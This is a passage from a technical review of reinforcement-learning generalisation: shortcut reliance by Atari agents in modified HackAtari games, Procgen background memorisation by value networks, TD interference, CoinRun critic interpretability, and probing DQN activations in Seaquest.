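| *Pong*: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 19 → −18 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball recoloured red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 259 → 8 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | not tested | 3,225 → 1,037 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

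The *Pong* results include Q-learning agents, so we don't need to infer a Q-network's behavior from actor-critic agents. All three Q-learning agents failed, and so did PPO. IMPALA was the exception, losing only 3 points, though it was a weaker player to begin with.

It is unclear whether IMPALA's larger network explains its results, because the paper describes the PPO agents' network inconsistently. The main text says they used DQN's network, while the appendix says they used one like IMPALA's. IMPALA's results also came from a separate software set-up. In a *Boxing* variation that swaps the fighters' positions, IMPALA's score and confidence interval are identical to those in the normal game, so the change may not have taken effect.

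Blüml and colleagues also tested object-mask agents against the still opponent. These agents scored 12, down from 18 in the normal game, so the OCCAM paper's figure of 20 may be somewhat high. Its main finding still holds, because PPO on ordinary frames scored −15 in the same test.

### How fair the human comparison is

The human players did not play *Pong* well. In the altered game they averaged −12.2, which is hardly better than the DQN agents' −15. The comparison rests on how much each group's score changed, measured relative to random play:

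$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

Here $M$ and $M'$ are the scores in the normal and altered games, and $R$ and $R'$ are a random agent's scores in those games, both −20.62 for *Pong*. DQN's change is −86%. The people gained 3 points, a change of +55%, because they scored only about 5 points above random play in the normal game. IMPALA lost 3 points, a change of only −10%.

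The human players also had an advantage because they all played the altered game last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning during it, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. Some players may have known what to expect, because the sample instruction page for *Freeway* states that all the cars are stopped, although the study also asked players to work out what had changed.

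This casts little doubt on the claim that the games became easier for people. In *Freeway*, players could walk across ten lanes of parked cars, and their average score doubled. But the paper also concludes that agents "consistently rely on shortcut learning", which doesn't follow from a fall in the agents' scores alone.

### Other reasons for a fall in score

*Breakout* is the clearest counterexample. Recolouring the paddle and ball cut DQN's score from 123 to 4, even though it changed neither the rules nor the ball's motion and made no cue misleading about where the ball would go. The network had learned to recognise objects with particular pixel values and did not recognise the recoloured ones. This is a serious weakness, but it is different from following a proxy.

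When the experimenters made all the bricks red instead, DQN scored 144, slightly more than in the normal game, while i-DQN's score fell from 259 to 103. Beylier and colleagues had found that recolouring the bricks ruined their Q-learning agents' performance. The two results may be compatible, because the network receives greyscale images, in which some colour changes nearly disappear.

In *Kangaroo*, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb up to her joey, but punching monkeys earns far more points, and the agents learned to do that. When the altered game removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, people's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, while DQN's fell from 9,669 to 19. DQN's score fell because the reward it had learned to collect was gone, not because it had mistaken one thing for another.

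A policy may also depend on how things used to move. In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across a road, and an agent that has learned to wait for a gap might wait forever behind a parked car. If this came from one shared shortcut, the agents should fail in similar ways. But HackAtari has another version that stops the cars at the edge, and the results there are quite different:

| *Freeway* version | DQN | C51 | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
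|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27 | 32 | 33 | 31 | 33 |
| All cars stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 35 |
| All cars stopped at the edge | 6 | 34 | 0 | 39 | 11 |

C51 and PPO did better than normal with the cars at the edge, but IMPALA, which had handled the other version perfectly, lost two thirds of its score. This looks more like general fragility in unfamiliar situations.

*Space Invaders* is harder to interpret. A three-pixel change on the original screen is less than two pixels on the network's input, and many people wouldn't notice it. After adjusting for random play, DQN lost 91% of its score, i-DQN 70%, IMPALA 29% and PPO 19%. The Q-learning agents may have used the shields as landmarks for where to stand and shoot, which would make the shields a proxy for a safe position. The networks may also have been very sensitive to small changes in the picture, and the scores alone can't distinguish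 these explanations.

### What the controls rule out

If an agent does worse on a simplified version of a game, it can't be because the new version demands more skill. But the new version can still be unfamiliar, and it can leave the agent with nothing it knows how to do, as in *Kangaroo*.

Retraining shows whether the same kind of agent can learn the altered game. In the first HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues report that PPO trained on normal *Pong* scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the still opponent, but PPO trained on the altered version from the start scored 18.1 on it. C51 could learn it too. The images in the altered *Pong* therefore contain enough information for these agents to learn to win. By contrast, PPO scored 0 on *Kangaroo* without its dangers and *Donkey Kong* without its barrels, even after training on them. A random player also scored 0 on both, so the agents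 probably never came across a reward to learn from.

However, retraining can't show why the original agent failed, because it would fix the problem whether the agent had been following the opponent or had merely been confused by unfamiliar pictures.

Selective masking removes one cue and leaves everything else in place. An invisible *Pong* opponent still plays normally, so the ball behaves as it did in training. If the agent now misses the ball, a change in the game's dynamics can't be the reason, but the strange-looking screen could be. Freezing the opponent keeps both paddles visible, so the screen looks much more normal, but later rallies may develop differently. DQN failed both tests, and reliance on the opponent's position would explain both failures.

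The scores against the still opponent also suggest that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle. A game of *Pong* ends when one side has 21 points, so an average score of 19 corresponds to winning about 21 to 2, and −15 to losing about 6 to 21. The agent loses a point only when it misses the ball. The opponent can't affect the ball while it is on its way to the agent, so where the agent should go doesn't depend on whether the opponent is moving.

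The agent's ratio of points won to points lost fell from 10.5 to about 0.29, more likely because it was often in the wrong place than because its winning shots had stopped working. If those shots had stopped working, rallies would have been longer, giving the agent more chances to miss. But longer rallies could account for the whole drop only if winning shots became about 37 times rarer relative to misses.

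The evidence that Q-learning agents rely on a proxy is therefore good for *Pong* and much weaker for the other games. A more direct test would be to shift only the image of the opponent's paddle, say 20 pixels up, while the real opponent plays on. If the agent is following the opponent, its own paddle should end up too high by a similar amount. If unfamiliar images merely disrupt the network, its errors should have no consistent direction. Recording the Q-values of "up" and "down" in each frame would also show whether the shifted paddle reverses their order.

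### Rewriting the games

Newer software would make that test easier to run. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules and graphics directly. HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in memory. For example, it can remove the monkeys from *Kangaroo* but can't move the ladders, because their positions aren't stored there. JAXtari can do both, and it also lets a program change any variable, such as the height of a paddle, between steps. A PPO agent can train on 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on a single graphics processor, which is fast enough to repeat such experiments many times.

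Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on modified versions. Overall, performance fell again, and improvements were rare. These experiments did not include a Q-learning agent, so they provide no direct evidence about Q-networks.

The paper also explains that agents trained on the original games can't simply be transferred to JAXtari, or the reverse, because small differences in implementation are enough to disrupt their play. JAXtari was designed to be as hard to learn as the originals, without matching every detail of the console. A transferred agent would face the same rules and objects, and in *Pong* presumably an opponent that still follows the ball. If it failed, that would not be evidence that it relied on a proxy, because the correlation it had learned to use would still hold.

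## Procgen backgrounds and values that depend on the level

The opponent's paddle in *Pong* predicts where the ball is because it follows the ball. The background in a platform game has no such link to events, and changing it wouldn't change where any jump lands. The background can still predict return if the agent plays the same levels repeatedly, because each background then identifies a level, and some levels take longer to finish than others.

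The usual benchmark for this problem is Procgen, a set of 16 games with levels generated by a program. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced it as a test of generalisation. Levels of the same game differ in layout, background, and the position and appearance of objects. In the standard easy setting, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then plays levels drawn from the full range, nearly all of them new to it. What it memorised in training mostly doesn't help on these levels, whereas it does help in ordinary Atari testing, where the agent plays the same game it trained on.

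### Two opening screens in Ninja

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares two levels of Ninja, a game in which the player runs right, past bombs, to a goal that gives a reward of 10. The opening screens show the same arrangement of player, bombs and platform, on a black background in one level and a blue one in the other. The correct move is the same in both. But a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one, and neither opening screen shows how far away the goal is.

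If the agent always reaches the goal, the opening screen of a level that takes $T$ steps is worth $10\gamma^T$:

| γ | Black level (24 steps) | Blue level (50 steps) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 9.76 | 9.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 7.86 | 6.05 | 1.81 |

Raileanu and Fergus used a discount factor of 0.999 on Procgen. A critic that couldn't distinguish the two levels would do best to predict 9.64 for both, and would be wrong by about 0.13 each time. To do better, it has to use the background or the colour of the walls. Their PPO agent, trained on 200 levels, gave the level with the black background the higher value.

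With a discount factor of 0.99, the same critic would be wrong by 0.90, and its squared error would be about 50 times as large (before any rescaling of rewards). Training with a lower discount factor therefore pushes the network much more strongly to learn which background belongs to which level. The Procgen study of Q-learning agents described below used 0.99.

The argument holds only if the rest of the level is out of sight. If the whole level were on the screen, a network could estimate its length from the layout, even in a new level.

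### Value accuracy and test scores

To test whether accurate values are associated with poor generalisation, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on new ones, but their critics had larger errors at the end of training. This is the opposite of what one would expect in a single environment, where good agents tend to have accurate critics. But the number of levels could explain both trends. A larger set is harder to memorise, and the agent also learns more from it, so the correlation doesn't show that accurate values themselves harm generalisation.

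They also observed that as the 200-level agent ran through a Ninja level, its critic's estimate rose almost in a straight line. The true value rises this way too, by about 0.01 per step, but the screens alone don't show how many steps are left. The critic of an agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such linear trend. In a comparison of different agents, they found that the values an agent gave to the opening screens of the same 200 levels varied less if it had trained on more levels.

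### Keeping the value out of the policy

PPO agents on Procgen usually have one network for the actor and the critic, so the information about a level that is needed to predict values also shapes the features the actor uses. Simply giving each its own network works badly, because the actor's training signal is too sparse and noisy to learn good features from. In their agent DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the actor's network to predict advantages as well, and used a second network to predict values. A variant, IDAAC, also trains the actor's network to make it hard to tell from its features which of two screens came earlier in an episode, so the features contain little information about how much of the level remains.

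A worked case shows why advantages depend less on the length of the level. Suppose that standing still for one step delays the goal by one step and changes nothing else. Its advantage is then

$$A = 10\gamma^{T+1} - 10\gamma^{T} = -(1-\gamma)\,10\gamma^{T}$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$ this is −0.0098 in the black level and −0.0095 in the blue one. The difference between the advantages is a thousandth of the difference between the values, so a network that predicts advantages gains almost nothing from recognising the background. The relative difference, however, is 2.6% for both. The reasoning also fails for a fatal action, whose advantage is −9.76 in one level and −9.51 in the other. Raileanu and Fergus say they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

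The separation helped. The table gives average scores over all 16 games as a percentage of PPO's. PPG is an earlier method that also separates the two networks but periodically trains the policy network to predict values.

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels, but DAAC beat it on new ones, which fits the theory. IDAAC's extra step made no clear difference, given a spread of about 6 points between runs. Two other versions generalised worse than DAAC. One added an advantage output to a single network, and the other kept two networks but had the policy network predict values. The gain therefore seems to require keeping the value loss away from the policy's features.

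The averages depend heavily on two games, BigFish and Plunder, where IDAAC scored four to five times as much as PPO on new levels. In Ninja, PPO scored 7.3 on training levels and 5.9 on new ones, while IDAAC scored 8.9 and 6.8. IDAAC did better on both, but its score dropped more on new levels than PPO's did. The same is true in Climber, and in Jumper the drops are equal. Raileanu and Fergus chose these three games to illustrate memorised level lengths, yet the gap between training and new levels didn't shrink in any of them. Some of IDAAC's advantage in these games probably comes from learning the training levels better.

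Raileanu and Fergus also took 1,000 screens from 20 training levels in each of these three games, redrew each screen with ten other backgrounds, and measured how much the networks' features and outputs changed. PPO's features and values changed more than the features and advantages of DAAC and IDAAC. The comparison of outputs is not quite fair, because advantages are usually much smaller numbers than values. The policies' action probabilities changed about equally in all the agents, but Raileanu and Fergus consider that result inconclusive because several Procgen actions do the same thing. So the experiment shows that backgrounds affect PPO's value estimates, but it doesn't show that backgrounds lead PPO to choose worse actions.

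### Q-networks have no separate policy

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) point out in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a Q-learning agent can't use this remedy, because its policy is just its Q-values. If those values have to be accurate on 200 levels, the network has to learn features that are irrelevant to choosing an action.

The background worsens the agent's choice of action only if it raises some actions' estimated values more than others, but a small difference is enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two Ninja levels differ in value by 1.81, while moving right is worth only 0.08 more than standing still in the short level and 0.06 more in the long one. If the network adds 1.81 to its estimates when the background is black, but adds about 4% more for standing still than for moving right, the agent stands still. Further updates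 would correct this mistake on training levels, but none have yet corrected it for a new level with an unfamiliar mix of colours.

A dueling network would not fully solve this problem. Its separate streams for state value and advantage share their convolutional layers, much like the single-network version that generalised worse than DAAC. Even with two fully separate networks, errors in the state value would still affect the advantage estimates. The loss compares the target with the sum of the two streams, so when the state value of a level is wrong, the update also changes the advantage of whichever action the agent took.

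Other remedies don't require a policy. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, randomly swap neighbouring positions in the last convolutional layer's output during training, to stop the network from linking reward to details of the scenery. They report better generalisation on Procgen. A Q-network could include the same layer.

### Value-based agents on Procgen

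Q-learning agents have done poorly on Procgen for most of its history. Ehrenberg, Kirk and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation*, tested DQN with various additions and found that some popular ones that help on Atari don't help on Procgen. They suspect that research on these methods has overfitted to benchmarks with too little variety.

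Jiang and colleagues got much better results with an agent called EDE, which builds on QR-DQN, the variant that predicts a distribution of returns. EDE has five sets of output layers that learn from different samples. During training it favours actions for which the five sets give different estimates, since a difference suggests that the agent hasn't tried those actions enough. Its median score on new levels was almost three times QR-DQN's. The table compares EDE with the two actor-critic agents, listing scores on training levels first and new levels second.

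| Game | PPO | IDAAC | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninja | 7.3 → 5.9 | 8.9 → 6.8 | 9.1 → 6.1 |
| Climber | 6.9 → 5.6 | 10.2 → 8.3 | 10.0 → 5.7 |
| Jumper | 8.3 → 5.9 | 8.7 → 6.3 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 → 8.6 | 9.8 → 9.4 | 6.6 → 6.7 |
| BigFish | 9.2 → 3.7 | 21.8 → 18.5 | 27.5 → 22.1 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 → 24.9 | 38.6 → 37.0 | 46.9 → 49.6 |

In the first three games, EDE does about as well as IDAAC on the training levels but loses considerably more performance on new ones, while in StarPilot it loses none. This is roughly what we would expect if a Q-network memorises level lengths in games where they vary a lot and the screen doesn't show them. CoinRun doesn't fit this pattern, though EDE barely learned that game. EDE and IDAAC differ in much more than whether they have a separate policy, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

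Jiang and colleagues looked for other explanations by training DQN and PPO on one level at a time. DQN learned as fast as PPO or slightly faster, so its difficulties begin when there are many levels. They then gave the last layers of the Q-network an extra input identifying the level. The network should no longer have needed the background to estimate values accurately, but the agent's scores on the training levels did not improve. Q-learning's difficulties in training therefore probably don't come from not knowing the level. They had not expected the extra input to help on new levels, because the level numbers carry no meaning there.

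They do regard memorised values as a real problem, and argue that predicting a distribution relieves it, because one opening screen can then have several possible returns. Their evidence is that QR-DQN generalised better than DQN. But a network that predicts a distribution still lowers its loss by recognising the level. For the two Ninja levels, it could predict even odds of 7.86 and 6.05, but its loss would be lower if it used the background to predict each value exactly. Predicting distributions also improves DQN on Atari, where there is no set of levels to tell apart.

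Their main explanation is limited exploration, which can cause failures even without backgrounds. They ran tabular Q-learning on a grid of 25 squares, always starting from one corner with the goal at the other end of the same row. Agents that explored by making occasional random moves learned the way along that row perfectly. They often failed when started from a different corner, because they had rarely visited the rest of the grid and their values there were wrong. Agents that deliberately tried neglected actions reached the goal from both corners. The tabular agents could not have mistaken a background for a cue, so a drop in score on new levels is not by itself evidence that an agent memorised the scenery.

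A more recent attempt, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), stabilises the values that Q-learning uses in its own targets. It reports improvements over the original PPO results on new Procgen levels, particularly in games with varied visuals and layouts. It attributes these improvements to the more stable values. That may well be right, but test scores can't show whether the network had stopped using backgrounds.

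### How far an update spreads

The way Q-learning trains a network may also encourage memorising. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measured how much an update on one state changes the network's output on another. For states $u$ and $v$ and a network output $f$ with weights $\theta$, the measure is

$$\bar\rho_{u,v} = \nabla_\theta f(u)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta f(v)$$

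This quantity is called interference, though a positive value can be useful. In a table, each state has its own entry, so interference between any two different states is zero and the table can't generalise.

Bengio and colleagues updated a network on one state in each of three Atari games and measured how the error changed on states up to 30 steps before and after it. When the network learned to copy the Q-values of an already trained agent, the error on nearby states fell too. When it learned by Q-learning, this improvement was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance. They compare the result to looking values up in a table.

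They suspect the cause is bootstrapping, which uses the network's own estimate for the next state as part of the target. In a run of six states with no rewards and no discounting, each state's target is the estimate for the next one. If the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each is below its target, and an update that raises them all moves them in the right direction. If they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign. An update that raises one state's value then makes its neighbour's error worse if it raises the neighbour's value too, so the network does better if its updates don't spread. Targets that relied less on bootstrapping did make the updates for neighbouring states more alike.

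Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that this kind of training first fits the parts of the value function that change abruptly between states, and that value-based agents end up with table-like updates, which carry over less to other states than updates in policy-gradient networks do. A network that stores values state by state has to tell the states apart, and on Procgen the background is an easy way to do it. Neither study tested whether Q-networks use the background this way.

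### What a CoinRun critic responds to

In *Understanding RL Vision*, the most detailed study of a value network on generated levels, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a PPO agent for about 2 billion steps on the original version of CoinRun, generating new levels throughout. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin at the end, so the value network's estimate amounts to the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for the time it will take ($\gamma = 0.999$).

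They wanted to know how much each unit $a_i$ in a hidden layer contributed to that estimate. Their method, integrated gradients, turns the whole layer up gradually from zero to its actual activations $a$ and adds up the effect along the way:

$$\text{contribution}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the part of the network between that layer and the value. Ordinary gradients miss the two redundant cues in $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, but this method gives each a contribution of ½, because increasing either cue still raises the output over the first half of the path from baseline to input.

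Hilton and colleagues then grouped the contributions into a few features, including ones for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value and hazards usually lowered it, but there were exceptions, which they suggest arise because some cues always appear together. For example, coins and long walls both mark the end of a level. If reaching the end should raise the value by 2%, the network can add 1% for each cue, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall.

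The features also explained some errors. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another point it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the grey-blue player, crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Neither mistake lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

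To check their interpretation, they edited the weights so that a given feature no longer reached later layers, then ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
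| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

This is much better evidence than a heatmap, because the interpretation predicted which hazards each edited agent would run into. (Enemies can turn round, which may explain the extra failures with right-moving ones.) But the interpretation is incomplete. Removing the feature caused well under half as many buzzsaw deaths as hiding the buzzsaws did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. The actor and critic share these layers, and features chosen for their effect on the value also affected the actor's choices, so in this agent, at least, the two relied on some of the same information.

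### Whether more levels cure it

All this may come from training on too few levels. With 25 million steps, 200 levels and episodes of 50 steps, an agent plays each level about 2,500 times. With 10,000 levels, it plays each one about 50 times and has far more backgrounds to remember. If every level were new and the program chose backgrounds independently of length, the background would predict nothing.

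Hilton and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. When they trained a PPO agent on only 100 CoinRun levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. They then varied the number of training levels, training two agents for each number. Two researchers judged what share of each agent's features made sense, for example by responding consistently to the same kind of object.

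| Training levels | Completed, training levels | Completed, new levels | Features that made sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 84% |

The last column averages four ratings that sometimes differed widely. For one of the 100-level agents, one researcher approved of 52.5% of the features and the other of 8.75%. The judges could also partly guess the number of levels from how smooth the value curves were. Hilton and colleagues propose that understandable features tend to appear when, and only when, training is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction, though they call this hypothesis "highly unproven". The completion rates are reliable and agree with what Raileanu and Fergus found using up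 to 10,000 levels.

So the objection is largely right about actor-critic agents. It is less reassuring about the standard benchmark, which uses 200 levels. That is near the top of the table, where the agents fail about a third of new levels. The objection is even less reassuring about ordinary Atari agents, which often see only a handful of layouts. The Sonic agents that could learn from the scoreboard alone had 47 levels.

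Both sets of experiments that varied the number of levels used PPO. If Q-learning updates spread less between states, a Q-network might need to train on more levels before it stops relying on backgrounds. To test this, one could train Q-networks on 200 and on 10,000 levels, swap the backgrounds as Raileanu and Fergus did, and check whether the actions' ranking by value changes.

Training on more levels can't remove every misleading cue, either. The agent that mistook a yellow-brown patch for a coin had trained on newly generated levels throughout. More levels also help only with features that the program varies. If the coin is at the far right of every level, a million levels will teach the agent no more than a hundred would about whether to go for the coin or the right-hand end, and some agents do run past a coin that has been moved.

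## Seaquest and what can be read from a network's activations

Swapping a background or hiding an opponent shows how an agent responds to a changed screen, but not what information its network extracted from the screen. To find that out, some researchers record the activations of a hidden layer and look for game variables in them. *Seaquest* is a good game for comparing their methods because the player dies when the submarine's oxygen runs out, but the oxygen level has little effect on the score before then.

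The player steers the submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers while an oxygen bar at the bottom of the screen shrinks. Surfacing with at least one diver on board refills the bar. The player loses a life if the bar empties or if the submarine surfaces without a diver. Surfacing with six divers earns a bonus, which reward clipping makes smaller in training. Zahavy and colleagues report that DQN scores about 5,000, compared with about 100,000 for human experts, and attribute the low score to the long delay before the agent is rewarded for rescuing divers.

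### Maps of the last hidden layer

DQN's last hidden layer has 512 units, so each screen corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space. A technique called t-SNE draws such points on a plane. It first turns the distance between each pair of points into a probability $p_{ij}$, which is high for close neighbours and almost zero for other pairs. It does the same for the positions $y$ on the plane, using a formula that falls off slowly with distance:

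$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

It then moves the points to minimize $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. Separating two close neighbours adds a lot to this sum, while putting two distant points side by side adds little. Close neighbours on the map are therefore usually neighbours in the network too, but the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean very little. Some distortion is unavoidable because 513 points can all be equally far from each other in 512 dimensions, but only three can on a plane.

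Mnih and colleagues made the best-known map of this kind from two hours of DQN's play in *Space Invaders*, and coloured each point by the network's estimate of state value. Screens that looked alike usually landed close together. So did some screens that looked different but had similar values, such as those with and without the player's shields late in a level, when the shields matter little. Screens full of enemy ships and nearly empty screens both had high values, because clearing the last ships brings a new formation to shoot at. When the researchers added half an hour of human play, many of the new points fell among the agent's.

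The smooth colours are weaker evidence than they look. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations $h(s)$, with weights $w_a$ and a constant $b_a$ for each action:

$$Q(s,a) = w_a\cdot h(s) + b_a, \qquad |Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)| \le \lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert h(s)-h(s')\rVert$$

Two screens with nearly the same activations must have nearly the same Q-values, even in an untrained network. But screens with the same Q-value can have very different activations. With weights of 1 and 1, for example, the activations (5, 0) and (0, 5) both give a value of 5. The more interesting observation is therefore that some different-looking screens ended up close together, but Mnih and colleagues show only a few examples of this.

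Zahavy and colleagues mapped 120,000 screens from each of three games as points and coloured them by variables such as the player's position. Their *Seaquest* map split mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had a diver. The network's value estimates rose and fell with the oxygen level and the number of enemies. Having a diver didn't raise them, but it did change the agent's behaviour. With a diver, the agent kept shooting until oxygen was critically low and then surfaced, whereas without one it rose to just below the surface and went on shooting there. It never visited the bottom of the sea or collected more than two divers.

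The diver affects choices more than value estimates, whereas score displays seemed to do the reverse in some games. Discounting is part of the reason. If the oxygen will last another 40 seconds, or 600 decisions, a life that a diver saves at the end of that time has a weight of only $0.99^{600} \approx 0.002$ now. With five seconds left, the weight is 0.47, and an accurate network should clearly value a diver.

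The map can't show why the network separates these screens. Two of the low-oxygen clusters consisted of screens on which the oxygen bar flickers, so the network may separate them because they look different, whether or not oxygen affects its choices. Zahavy and colleagues use *Breakout* to argue that DQN's features reflect the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. An emulator bug sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and the screens where this happens formed their own cluster, with values as high as those for a finished tunnel. But the ball is visible above the wall on those screens, so the network could also be separating them by appearance.

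### Probing for game variables

Probes read the activations directly, without a two-dimensional map, and training them leaves the network's own weights unchanged. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible value $k$ of the variable and turns the sums into probabilities:

$$P(k\mid h) = \frac{\exp(u_k\cdot h + c_k)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j\cdot h + c_j)}$$

The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the oxygen level for itself from whatever remains of the picture.

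Probes need correct labels. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) took these from the console's 128 bytes of memory, using commented source code to identify which bytes hold which variables in 22 games. Their software, AtariARI, outputs these variables with every frame. For *Seaquest* there are 18, including the oxygen meter. A byte has 256 possible values, so each probe is a 256-way classifier, and a prediction that is off by one counts as wrong.

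Anand and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (how many of the probe's positive answers are right) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose oxygen is low on 100 of 1,000 screens, and a probe labels 80 screens as low, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 score is 0.67. A probe that always output "not low" would be right 90% of the time but have an F1 score of 0. For variables with many values, the reported score is an average.

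The table gives F1 scores by type of variable, averaged over the games, on frames from random play. ST-DIM, Anand and colleagues' own method, trains a network without rewards to match parts of one frame with the next. In the last column, the whole network learned from the labels, so those scores are a rough upper limit.

| Variables | Always the commonest value | Untrained network | ST-DIM | Trained on the labels |
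|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects' positions | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Player's position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects' positions | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The untrained network has random weights, but its filters still pass on much of the image. If a probe on a trained agent scored 0.5 for the display variables, that would not show that the agent had learned to extract them, because a probe on the untrained network scores higher.

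Anand and colleagues probed only one game-playing agent, which was trained with PPO and whose features fed both the policy and the critic. On frames from its own games, the average F1 score was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for the untrained network. In *Seaquest*, the PPO agent scored 0.50 and the untrained network scored 0.64. The PPO agent beat the untrained network only in *Tennis*. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't give a separate score for oxygen.

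A low probe score doesn't show that the information is missing, either. The PPO agent reached the maximum score of 21 in *Pong*, yet probes of its features scored 0.09, about the same as for the untrained network. An agent can't play that well without information about where the ball is going. It may need only the ball's rough position relative to its paddle, while the probe had to give exact positions. The information may also be in a form that a linear probe can't read.

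Published probe results for DQN or Rainbow are hard to find. A Q-network might keep more information than a PPO agent because it has to estimate the value of every action, or it might also score below the untrained network.

### Features lost during training

There is some reason to expect Q-networks to lose features during training. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found that the number of independent features in value networks trained by bootstrapping fell with more updates, and performance typically fell with it.

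To count independent features, one can put the activations for many screens into a matrix, with one row per screen, and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the activations extend in each independent direction. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for nearly all of the total:

$$\text{srank} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_k}{\sum_i \sigma_i} \ge 0.99\right\}$$

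Four singular values of 25 give an effective rank of 4. Values of 90, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1 have the same total but give an effective rank of 2, because the first two make up 99.5% of the total.

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, found a related problem in which networks trained on a series of changing targets gradually lost the ability to fit new ones quickly. This did the most harm in games with rare rewards. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* describes how to measure this loss of capacity in DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow. The experimenter saves a copy of the network every million frames, then trains each copy for 10,000 updates to imitate a new network with random weights. A closer match means the copy has more capacity left.

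A falling rank doesn't show which game variables the network has lost. *Seaquest* has 18 actions, so a last hidden layer with only 18 independent directions could still produce any combination of Q-values. Oxygen seems likely to be one of the lost variables, since it rarely affects the next few rewards, but checking this would require probing for it throughout training. These studies also don't explain the PPO agent's low probe scores, because PPO trains its features partly through the policy.

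### Screens that maximise a Q-value

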